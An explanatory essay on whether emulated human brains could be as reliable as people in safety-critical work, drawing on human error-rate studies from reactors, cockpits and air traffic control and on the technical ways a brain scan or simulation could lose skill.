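# Whether emulated human minds would be as reliable as people in safety-critical work

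## What an emulated mind is and what matching a human worker means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer program would model the parts of one particular brain, and how they interact, in enough detail to behave as that brain would. The person whose brain supplies the data is the original, and the running program is the emulation. No human emulation exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts work on mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage. The most publicised demonstration since then involved a fruit fly (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, 2026).

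The question here is whether an emulation could keep aircraft apart, fly an airliner or run a reactor as dependably as a person, which is narrower than whether anyone could build one. It needs careful wording because "as dependably as a person" has several meanings, and an emulation could satisfy one while failing the rest.

### From a brain to a running program

Most later work starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that two Oxford researchers wrote after a workshop in 2007. It divides the job of emulating a brain into scanning, translation and simulation.

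To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice finely enough to show the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. The slicing destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first recording neural activity in the living animal or person, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs.

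Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, assigns it a cell type and estimates the quantities that govern its behaviour. The builders then add update rules, which specify how neurons and synapses change with activity and so how the brain learns. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders would not need to understand the brain as a whole. If they had the parts and the local rules right, competent behaviour should follow, even if nobody could explain how. This would be a problem for a safety engineer, who would have no design document to check and could not point to the part of the program that keeps aircraft apart.

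People deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, so a running emulation would need a body. This could be a simulated body in a virtual environment, or a physical body, such as a robot, that exchanges signals with the model. A simulated body might be enough for an emulated air traffic controller, who could work in a virtual room with a live radar display and a voice link to the pilots. An emulated plant operator who has to walk out and close a valve would need a physical body.

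### Simulation and emulation

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, possibly through different internal causes. An emulation also reproduces the system's own internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

They define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's output is a function g of its state. A program has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The program simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It also emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f when each program state is paired with a brain state.

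Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between an imitation and an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a program trained on years of a controller's radio transcripts could sound perfect through a thousand routine shifts but lack the information it needs to handle an emergency that the transcripts do not contain.

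Much current work on "digital twins" is simulation rather than emulation. Researchers recently fitted individual models to the brain scans of 6,986 people, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. The team tuned the 90 brain regions in each model until the simulated scan signal resembled the person's own. A Stanford project will train one AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Neither project has the neuron-level detail that would preserve a particular person's ability to do a job.

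Sandberg and Bostrom themselves point out a problem with the formal definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outputs no longer agree. Under the strict definition, nobody could simulate even this small system for long. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation and its original would then make different decisions on the same shift, much as the original would if she could work the shift twice. The emulation would have to match the original in the range of things it does and how often it does each of them, including mistakes.

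A program could qualify as an emulation because of how it is built and still be a poor likeness of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions fit the biological brain.

### The levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of achievements, from a catalogue of brain parts up to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
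|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that every object has its entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Activity of a kind that real brains show, such as slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, but of nobody in particular |
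| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the original's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill, and be accepted in, a particular social role |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original person |

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the level relevant to employment is 6a, social role-fit. An emulation at this level could, for example, perform all the tasks of some normally human job. In the limiting case, it would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original person could not tell whether the answers came from that person or the emulation.

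They think that builders could probably reach level 6a, and every level below it, without making a strong assumption about metaphysics. Level 6b does depend on one, that the same mental state can occur in quite different physical materials. A controller's job doesn't require this assumption, because a program that keeps aircraft apart does so whether or not it is conscious. We can therefore set aside much of the philosophy when asking about reliability. But level 6a still depends on two scientific assumptions, either of which could turn out to be false: that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and that below some level of detail the finer physics stops mattering.

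Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how level 6a relates to the levels beneath it. They call the three top levels poorly understood and leave them largely unexamined. An emulation meets the criterion for level 5 if it keeps *most* of the original's skills, which is not enough for a pilot to fly safely. So although level 5 seems the natural route to a job, since an employer would want to emulate someone who already does it well, a generic level 4 emulation with a full human capacity to learn might do better after ordinary training.

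Level 6a also does not specify an error rate, and the personalised Turing test would not measure one. Suppose the original makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions and the emulation once in 1,000. If old colleagues watched 100 decisions by each, they would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no serious error from the original and a 90 per cent chance of seeing none from the emulation, so they would usually not detect the difference.

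### Performance and reliability

A safety-critical role is a job in which an error can directly kill or injure people or cause a major accident. Industry tends to apply the term to individual tasks. For British pipeline operators, UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025) identifies tasks in which human performance could start a major accident or fail to limit the harm from one. Maintaining a pressure alarm therefore counts, as does opening a pipe.

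In safety-critical work, performance, meaning how well a worker does a task on average, is different from reliability, meaning how rarely the work goes badly wrong.

In air traffic control, the difference can be measured. Aircraft approaching a runway fly in a line, and controllers manage the gaps between them. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* generally requires American controllers using a single radar to keep aircraft less than 40 miles from it at least 3 nautical miles apart, with larger gaps behind heavy aircraft. Gaps that are too wide waste runway capacity. Van Baren, Chalon-Morgan and Treve (2015), in *The current practice of separation delivery at major European airports*, analysed about 50,000 flights in dense traffic at five airports. Near the runway, the average gap exceeded the required minimum by 0.5 to 1.0 miles, and the standard deviation of that buffer, a measure of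 its spread, was about 0.5 miles.

Suppose two controllers both leave an average gap of 4 miles where the minimum is 3, so the runway handles the same traffic under either of them. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.25 miles for Controller A and 0.5 miles for Controller B. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, A breaks the minimum about once in 32,000 gaps and B about once in 44.

Real gaps may not follow a normal distribution, and the controller does not cause all of the spread. Van Baren and colleagues note that the final approach speed of a single aircraft type can vary by 20 knots either way. The point about averages still holds, however. Jeddi (2007) proposed that separation standards specify a target value and a variance as well as a minimum, because the separation controllers achieve is a random variable.

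Even the variance can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose Controller A forgets about an aircraft once in every 2,000 gaps, leaving a gap of about 1 mile instead of 4. A's average gap shrinks by roughly three metres, and the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 0.26 miles. A still looks at least as good as B on both figures. Yet if B's gaps follow a normal distribution, B would let a gap shrink to 1 mile only about once in a billion. The usual measure of reliability is therefore the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and each kind of error needs its own count.

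### Three senses of matching

The claim that an emulation matches a human controller could mean that it behaves like its original, which is called fidelity. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) proposes brain models that carry out perceptual, cognitive and motor tasks. Its fairly concrete standard for fidelity is that a model should match the reaction times and error patterns of living organisms as well as their neural signals. An emulation that is faithful in this sense makes the same mistakes as its original, at the same rate.

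The claim could also mean parity, meaning that the emulation has the same error rates as competent people in the job, regardless of who was emulated. Or it could be about system safety, meaning that the whole workplace, including its other staff, alarms and procedures, is as safe with the emulation as without it.

British law on self-driving vehicles distinguishes parity with human drivers from system safety. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* directs ministers to write safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes skilled drivers who are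 not always careful and drivers who are distracted or drunk. Defining parity for an emulated controller also requires deciding which humans to compare it with.

The Department for Transport expects vehicles that drive carefully and competently to make the roads safer overall. That is plausible for cars, but it also depends on how everyone else on the road behaves. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that an overcautious vehicle could provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

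An example with invented numbers shows how fidelity, parity and system safety can differ. In a small control room, a competent controller overlooks one conflict between aircraft in 10,000. A colleague watching the same traffic misses one in 100 of the conflicts that the controller overlooks. If the two lapses are independent, one conflict in a million gets past both.

An emulation can copy its original faithfully and still make the work less safe. Suppose the original is a careless controller who overlooks one conflict in 1,000, and the emulation reproduces him exactly. One conflict in 100,000 now gets through, ten times as many as before. The increase comes from the employer's choice of whom to copy, not from an error in the scan or the model.

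An emulation could have parity alone if it had retrained so thoroughly since its scan that the original's old workmates would not recognise its way of working. Suppose it overlooks one conflict in 10,000, as a competent person would. After months without seeing it make a mistake, its human colleague stops checking closely and misses one in ten of its oversights. One conflict in 100,000 again gets through, even though the emulation is as good as the person it replaced.

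A system can stay as safe as before without either. Suppose the scan lost part of a competent original's skill, so the emulation overlooks one conflict in 1,000, and the manager adds an automatic alarm that misses only one in ten of the conflicts both workers overlook. The room's overall miss rate returns to one in a million, but with the alarm and a competent human controller it would have been one in ten million. "As safe as before" is a weaker test than "as safe as it would otherwise have been", and Parliament chose a version of the stronger test for the roads.

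System safety is what passengers have reason to care about, but nobody can establish it by examining the emulation alone, because it also depends on how the colleague behaves and what the alarm catches. Parity is closer to what an examiner can test in a single candidate. Fidelity is useful as evidence, though it sets no safety standard. An original's thirty years without a serious error are evidence of an emulation's reliability only to the extent that the emulation is faithful.

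## How often people err in safety-critical jobs and how this is measured

Requiring emulated minds to be as reliable as competent people is a usable standard only if someone knows how often competent people err. Engineers have tried to calculate error rates from tables, researchers have counted errors in simulators, and observers have sat behind airline pilots on ordinary flights. Their estimates range from about one error in 20 attempts to one in several thousand. Some of this variation arises because people find some tasks much harder than others. The rest comes from disagreement over what counts as an error or an opportunity to make one.

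Engineers measure how often people err by dividing errors by opportunities for error, and they call the result the human error probability. If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the probability for that task is 0.003. The same operators might misread it 30 times in 1,000 while two alarms are sounding, so a human error probability always refers to a task under stated conditions. Conditions that raise or lower the probability are called performance shaping factors, and typically include time pressure, fatigue, a confusing display, a badly written procedure and lack of practice.

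### Calculating an error rate from tables

Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to count enough operator errors in them, so engineers estimate those errors using methods called human reliability analysis. This lets a safety assessment cover people as well as pumps and valves. The first of these methods to come into broad use was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

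A THERP analyst splits a job into steps and identifies how each could go wrong. The operator might skip the step, pick the wrong control, act too early or too late, or turn a valve too far. The THERP handbook gives probabilities for such errors, which the analyst raises or lowers to account for performance shaping factors. The analyst then draws the job as a tree that branches into success and failure at every step, multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, and adds the results.

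The tree also has branches for catching mistakes. Say a worker connects emergency ventilation equipment wrongly 3 times in 1,000, a colleague who checks the work misses half of the wrong connections, and staff reading the flow gauge miss 15 per cent of the rest. The probability that the equipment is connected wrongly and nobody notices is 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 1 in 4,400. The colleague's miss rate is high because THERP allows for dependence, the tendency of a second person to share the first one's mistake.

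HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. J. C. Williams introduced it in the mid-1980s, and British industry still uses it widely. One table lists generic tasks, each with a nominal error probability for good conditions. Another lists conditions that produce errors, each with the largest factor by which it can multiply the nominal figure. The assessor picks the task and the conditions that apply, then judges how much of each condition's maximum effect is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier for each condition is:

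(maximum effect − 1) × proportion present + 1

HEART assigns a nominal error probability of 0.003 to the task of returning a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking. A shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors can multiply this probability by up to 11. If the assessor judges that 0.4 of the full effect is present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The estimate becomes 0.003 × 5 = 0.015, or about one error in 67 attempts.

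The weak point in this calculation is the assessor's choice of 0.4, since choosing 0.1 would give 0.006 and choosing 0.8 would give 0.027. The nominal value is also uncertain, with a published range of 0.0008 to 0.007. HEART also multiplies the effects of different conditions as if they were independent. In one textbook case, an inexperienced operator has low morale, conflicting objectives, a poor sense of the risk and a task that runs against habit. Together, these five conditions multiply the nominal value by about 90, from 0.003 to 0.27. If the same operator were also short of time, as in the first example, the result would be 1.36, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

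HEART's conditions can only make performance worse, so its multipliers are never below 1. The lowest error rate it could assign to an emulated operator that never tired or lost concentration is therefore the nominal value, which is a figure for people working in good conditions.

### Testing the predictions on reactor crews

Barry Kirwan, a human reliability specialist, tested THERP, HEART and a third method in the 1990s. He found HEART reasonably accurate, though not clearly better or worse than the other two. A more demanding test took place in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator at Halden, Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated emergencies there, and 13 teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions of how often the crews would fail. The methods included HEART and several relatives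 of THERP. The crews did not know which emergencies they would face, and the staff who scored them did not know the predictions.

One emergency was a broken tube in a steam generator, the vessel in which the reactor's radioactive water heats the separate water that becomes steam for the turbine. The crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the basic version, 1 of the 14 crews exceeded the time limit. The same crews also did this task in a harder version, in which a steam pipe broke as well and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. Seven of the 14 then exceeded the limit, although all of them eventually found the leak.

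The analysts disagreed with each other by much more than that. For the tube-rupture tasks, their estimates of the same probability typically differed by a factor of about 100, even after the NRC excluded the highest and lowest. For a second emergency, a loss of feedwater, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports an overall spread of a factor of nearly 1,000 and attributes it to unclear guidance, which left a lot to each analyst's knowledge and experience.

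Taken together, the estimates ranked the harder tube-rupture tasks correctly. But many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, often because they assumed that a crew with the right procedure would follow it to the end. The simulated emergencies did not fit the procedures neatly, so the operators had to use their judgement. No method was consistently cautious, which is a problem for a regulator that uses a supposedly conservative method to screen out small risks.

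The loss-of-feedwater scenario shows how much a count of failures can leave out. The steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew must start "bleed and feed", releasing hot water from the reactor system while pumping in cold. Under the procedure, the crew should start when the water level in two of the three generators falls below 12 per cent. In the harder version, two of the three level gauges gave false readings above that mark. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews could be analysed, and seven of them failed to start bleed and feed before the generators boiled dry.

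That leaves three successes, but only one of those crews had recognized that the readings were false. Its slow work at an earlier step meant the generators took longer to empty, and the experts marked it down for waiting even then. The other two crews started because pressure in the reactor system had risen. One had switched on a safety system that the plant did not yet need, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators as the procedure required. The NRC calls these two successes spurious.

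All seven crews that failed still started bleed and feed before the core would have suffered damage, between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry. Most analysts had assumed that one failure would make the next more likely, and their predictions were too pessimistic. They had paid too little attention to the new information crews would get. Once the generators were empty, the level readings settled into flat lines at different heights, which made the faulty gauges much easier to spot.

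The small sample of 14 crews limits the conclusions about the easier tasks. For tasks that none of the 14 crews failed, the NRC's 90 per cent interval for the true error probability runs from 1 in 10,000 to 13 in 100. The study could therefore show that an estimate for a hard task was far too low, but it could provide very little evidence about whether a competent crew fails an easy task once in 100 attempts or once in 5,000. Error rates in that range matter most when judging whether an emulation is reliable enough for routine safety-critical work.

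### Counting errors in simulators

Two projects collect data from the simulator training that reactor operators are required to do. According to *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* (2014), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built SACADA because a lack of suitable data was holding back estimates of human error. It worked with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant so that the system would fit into ordinary training. Plant staff choose the tasks that matter in each exercise and record whether the crew managed them. One set of SACADA data contains 25,784 crew performances on 2,014 actions. The NRC has published part of the database, with results up to March 2019 for detecting alarms, reading instruments, diagnosing the situation, deciding on a response and carrying it out.

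The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX project measures errors in finer detail. Its experts review video, plant data and procedure logs, and score each small action that the procedure calls for. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) gives counts from 165 training sessions between 2017 and 2019, in which licensed operators ran simulators of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor with a fully digital control room. The rates in the last column are calculated from those counts.

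| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a reading with a set value | 6,930 | 1 | 1 in 6,930 |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 1 in 504 |
| Identifying the plant's overall condition | 197 | 1 | 1 in 197 |
| Operating a simple control, such as closing a valve | 2,762 | 37 | 1 in 75 |
| Controlling a changing process, such as cooling the reactor | 556 | 29 | 1 in 19 |
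| Diagnosing the fault | 12 | 0 | Unknown |

Operators are most reliable when reading instruments. Kim, Park and Presley counted 27 errors in 22,792 monitoring tasks, about 1 in 840, in *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* (2021). None of the 27 was an omission. Operators err more than 40 times as often when controlling a changing process. An emulation could therefore be much more reliable than people at one part of the job and much less reliable at another.

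The diagnosis row is the most troubling because diagnosis is a large part of the reason for having a human mind in the control room, and the records contain only 12 attempts at it. Park and colleagues calculate that zero errors in 12 attempts is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1 in 7. The Halden results suggest that the rate can be even higher when instruments give misleading readings. To show that an emulated operator diagnoses faults as reliably as a person, researchers would first have to find out how reliably people diagnose them.

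The tools operators use also affect the baseline. The computerised procedure in the Korean simulators makes operators click on every instruction as they complete it. Kim and colleagues report that crews using it took 8.2 minutes on average from reactor shutdown to the end of the diagnostic procedure, against 5.8 minutes in older control rooms. But these crews varied less, and the software stopped them from skipping steps at will.

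HuREX also uses a fairly lenient definition of error, counting an action only if it contributes to a wrong operation of equipment, a wrong move through the procedure or a wrong message to someone outside the control room. An operator who opens the wrong screen, notices and switches to the right one has not made an error under this definition. The published rates therefore cover only slips that operators did not correct at the first chance.

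Crews in the digital control rooms later corrected 65 of the 251 errors counted, or about a quarter. They corrected 15 of the 27 monitoring errors but only 10 of the 77 made in carrying out actions. Kim and colleagues point out that most recordings last between 3 and 40 minutes. The recordings leave out corrections made later, when a new shift takes over or the crew rechecks its work once the plant is stable, so the real share of errors corrected is probably higher.

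### Watching pilots on ordinary flights

People in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. A line operations safety audit avoids this problem by putting an observer in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and guaranteeing that the crew will face no consequences for what the observer sees. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises observations from more than 4,500 such flights at 25 airlines.

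About 80 per cent of the flights had at least one crew error, and the average was about three per flight. Crews did not notice or did not respond to about 45 per cent of their errors. About 25 per cent of the errors had consequences: 6 per cent led to a further error, and 19 per cent put the aircraft into what the auditors call an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong altitude or making an unstable approach. At three errors a flight, that is roughly one undesired state for every two flights.

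These percentages also show that good outcomes do not always come from good error-catching. At least 20 per cent of all errors were ones that the crew did not respond to and that did no harm, even if the crew also left every harmful error alone. Those flights were safe because the error did not matter much or because something else made up for it.

Some kinds of error are much more dangerous than others. Procedural errors, such as missing a checklist item, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of those that had consequences. Aircraft handling errors, which include setting the automation wrongly, made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of those that had consequences. An emulated pilot who made the usual three errors a flight could be considerably more dangerous than a human pilot if more of them were handling errors.

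Other observers have found more errors. One airline's first audit recorded errors on 94 per cent of flights, with up to 20 on a single flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In another study published by the Foundation, observers on 60 flights logged 899 deviations in checklist use, monitoring and operating procedures. That is about 15 per flight, five times the average in Merritt and Klinect's archive, probably because the observers used a wider definition that included departures from procedure that were not necessarily errors. Any claim that an emulation makes as few errors as a pilot would need to be based on the same definition for both.

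One case from those 60 flights shows how an error can get past several checks. An airline had a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s, and only a few required the first officer to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. On one of these aircraft the first officer did not do this, perhaps out of habit from flying the others. The crew then went through two more checklists that included the relevant settings and missed the mistake both times.

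The number of deviations per flight in that study ranged from 1 to 38, so the average describes few crews well. Some of the variation is related to discipline. In Klinect's figures, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews averaged 2.1 unintentional errors on flights where they broke no rules on purpose and 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach, although both groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties. This does not prove that breaking one rule causes other mistakes, but it suggests that an employer choosing whom to emulate could get someone much more or much less reliable than the average pilot.

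### One fatal error in a billion

Airliners seldom crash, which is hard to reconcile with three errors a flight. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates human reliability from crashes instead and reaches a much higher figure. The post tries to explain why machine learning had advanced faster in language and images than in driving. It proposes that researchers score models on average performance, whereas a driver has to avoid disaster in the worst case, and that humans are extremely good at this.

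The post's estimate for pilots starts from around 40 million commercial flights a year before the pandemic, of which only a handful ended in a fatal crash. If each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash the plane, pilots have 4 billion chances a year and fail at about one in a billion. American drivers have one death per 100 million miles, so if they make 100 decisions per mile, they fail fatally once in 10 billion decisions. For comparison, the best models make about one error in 1,000 on a simple test of reading handwritten digits, according to the post.

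The author calls these rough estimates, and the figure of 100 chances per flight is a guess. With 10 chances the estimate would be one in 100 million, and with 1,000 it would be one in 10 billion. The accident record alone supports a rate of about one fatal crash per 10 million flights. A commenter objects that drivers make far more than 100 decisions a mile and can correct most of the bad ones with another decision, so few of those decisions are life-or-death.

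The more serious problem is that the one-in-a-billion figure describes air travel, not an individual pilot. An airliner has two pilots, automation, warning systems and air traffic controllers, and an error usually has to get past several of them to kill anyone. If the co-pilot misses one in 10 of the captain's potentially fatal mistakes, and the warning systems miss one in 100 of the mistakes that get past the co-pilot, only one in 1,000 goes uncaught. A captain who made such a mistake once in a million chances would then cause one disaster in a billion, so the captain alone would be a thousand times less reliable than the post's figure suggests.

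The safety audits support the same conclusion. At three errors a flight, 40 million flights a year contain about 120 million errors. If each flight offers 100 opportunities for error, crews err on about 3 per cent of them. This error rate and the fatal crash rate do not measure quite the same thing, because a missed callout is not an opportunity to crash the plane. But the gap between 120 million errors and a handful of fatal crashes is much too wide to be explained by individual pilots getting everything right.

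The post's method is unfair to pilots in one respect, because it attributes every fatal crash to them, including those that began with a mechanical failure, and ignores the crashes they prevent. Pilots deal with malfunctions or other abnormal situations on about a fifth of flights. An emulation that made no more slips than a pilot but handled malfunctions less well would make flying more dangerous.

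A commenter asked whether deliberate crashes should count as errors. The post's author replied that murder is closer to misalignment, meaning that an agent has the wrong goals, than to error, and cited eight suspected cases on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights. Passengers have little reason to care about this distinction, so an emulated pilot would also have to match that rate of about one in 125 million flights, which simulator sessions don't measure.

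Another comment on *Humans are very reliable agents* suggests an advantage that emulations might have over other software. People have designed everyday jobs around human mistakes, so the existing safeguards work less well for a machine that makes different ones. A faithful emulation would make the same mistakes as people, and existing alarms and checklists should catch them about as often as they do now. Those safeguards would not give the same protection against new kinds of error from the scan or the model.

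People supply much of the error correction themselves, which is a good reason not to give the system all the credit for reliability. A driver who drifts out of lane steers back, and one who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. A measure of individual reliability that excluded these corrections would leave out part of what makes someone good at the job.

In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people ran simplified reactor simulators alone. Licensed operators corrected 12 of their 52 errors on the simpler simulator and 3 of 27 on the more complicated one. Nuclear engineering students corrected 6 of 68 and none of 82. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the ability to catch one's own errors improves with expertise and that catching them gets harder as the plant gets more complex.

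They also suggest that a lone expert catches far fewer errors than the reply requires. In all three recoveries on the complicated simulator, the operator had not noticed the error and corrected it only when the procedure called for the same task again, or for a related one. Park and colleagues conclude that these corrections may depend more on the quality of the procedure than on the operator's expertise.

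An emulation would need whatever part of the skill of catching slips belongs to the person, and it could lose that part while keeping the person's other abilities. If an operator slips once in 100 actions and catches nine slips in ten, one action in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. An emulation that slipped just as often but caught only eight in ten would leave one in 500, twice the operator's rate, yet the two would score the same on a test that counted only first attempts.

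## How a brain emulation is built and where skill could be lost

Builders could lose part of a worker's skill at any stage from the scan to the running program. Engineers could find some of the errors responsible by running the emulation again with different settings. They could not rescan the brain for something the first scan had missed, because scanning destroys it.

### Gaps in the wiring diagram

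A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to djbinder's LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026). Tracing software that missed one synapse in 1,000 would leave out 170 billion.

The damage would depend on whether the missing synapses were scattered or clustered. Suppose an air traffic controller's memory of a rarely used emergency procedure depends on 10,000 synapses. If the software misses one in 1,000 at random, the memory loses about ten synapses and probably survives. If the software misses a whole branch of a neuron, it misses every synapse on that branch, and the memory could lose hundreds.

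When researchers checked a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it had left out connections. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that omissions like these in an emulated person could look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the scan. An emulated controller with such a gap might work normally for years, until an emergency required the missing procedure.

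Human reviewers could not check the wiring diagram of a whole brain. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the tracing software's mistakes, and at that rate a complete brain would take about 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reviewers have fully corrected only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the largest human sample. AI tracing software is improving quickly and may remove most of this work, but an employer would then rely on a diagram that no person had fully checked.

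Animal studies suggest that general abilities would survive many scattered errors. In worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between animals, yet they all crawl and feed. But small differences in the right place can have large effects. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes a comparison of male and female fruit flies, which respond very differently to some of the same stimuli. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or take a different form in females, mostly in regions that handle decisions and control behaviour. An emulated controller would probably keep its ability to see, talk and reason, but a specialised skill that depends on a small group of neurons would be at more risk.

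### Wrong guesses about cells

The electron microscopes used to make most wiring diagrams show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images don't show which neurotransmitters a neuron releases, which receptors are at its synapses or which ion channels are in its membrane. Builders have to infer these details because they determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

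Expansion microscopy is a partial solution. It swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can label four to six kinds of protein in one pass, or up to 20 over several rounds. But builders would have to decide in advance which proteins to label, and, as djbinder notes, they might learn only afterwards that they had left out one that mattered.

Unlike a missed synapse, a wrong inference about a type of cell would affect every cell of that type. If the builders set the firing threshold slightly too high throughout one visual area, the emulated controller might be slower to notice a faint or partly hidden symbol on the radar display. It would still have all the original's memories and would seem like the original on an inattentive day.

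### Biological detail left out

Builders also choose how much of each neuron to model. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point. More realistic ones divide it into compartments, sometimes thousands, and calculate the voltage in each. Modellers merge compartments to reduce computation, which gradually increases the model's errors. Linssen and Koene say that no established rule determines how many compartments are enough, and that the answer depends partly on the inputs used to test the model. This is a worry for safety-critical work because a simplified model that is accurate for ordinary inputs could fail on the unusual ones that an emergency produces.

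Other details affect whole regions of the brain. The COMT gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. People with one common variant tend to do better on tests of working memory, apparently because more dopamine remains available. Air traffic controllers rely on working memory to keep track of several aircraft at once. A model that left out dopamine could not represent this difference between people, and might give an emulation a better or worse working memory than its original.

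Studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence test scores, each accounting for a tiny part of the variation. Linssen and Koene take this as a warning that details of a brain that look negligible individually could matter in combination. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because genes also influence how a brain grows, and a good scan of an adult brain would already include the results of that growth.

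### Time steps and rounding

A computer has to simulate a brain in steps, calculating the state of every neuron at fixed intervals. Suppose the interval is 1 millisecond, and two neurons should fire 0.2 and 0.8 milliseconds after the last calculation. The program assigns both firings to the same step. A third neuron connected to both then receives their signals at the same time, and may fire when it shouldn't.

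Updating neurons at fixed time steps creates false synchrony across a large network, in which groups of neurons fire together only because of the program's clock. The effect gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving their length typically doubles the computation. Nobody knows how a moderate amount of false synchrony would affect an emulated person's work. Fixed time steps could also interfere with learning. In many models, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after, and a program that puts both events in one step loses their order.

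Rounding can cause a similar problem. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits, but some brain models use 8 bits or fewer to save memory. Eight bits allow 256 values, so if a synapse's strength runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. If each practice session should strengthen the synapse by 0.001, the program rounds the result back to the old value each time. After 100 sessions, the synapse should be stronger by 0.1 but hasn't changed. An emulated pilot with this fault might fly well on the first day but never improve with practice.

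Numerical faults are among the easiest to look for. Linssen and Koene recommend that engineers run the same emulation with a shorter interval or more bits and see whether anything changes. If nothing does, the original setting was probably precise enough, at least for the situations they tested.

### A poor body or poor senses

Some human skill lies outside the brain, because the spinal cord helps control movement. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a study of the fruit fly, found that the neurons driving each body part respond mainly to sensors in that part, through local loops. If builders scanned only a person's brain, they would have to write software to replace the equivalent circuits in the spinal cord. An emulated controller who looks at a screen and talks might lose little skill, but a pilot could lose much more. In the airline audits, handling errors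 were the most likely to have consequences.

Connecting the brain to a body also requires many small decisions. In 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity affects, for example, the speed of a turn. If a setting like this were badly chosen, an emulated pilot would push the controls too hard or too gently every time.

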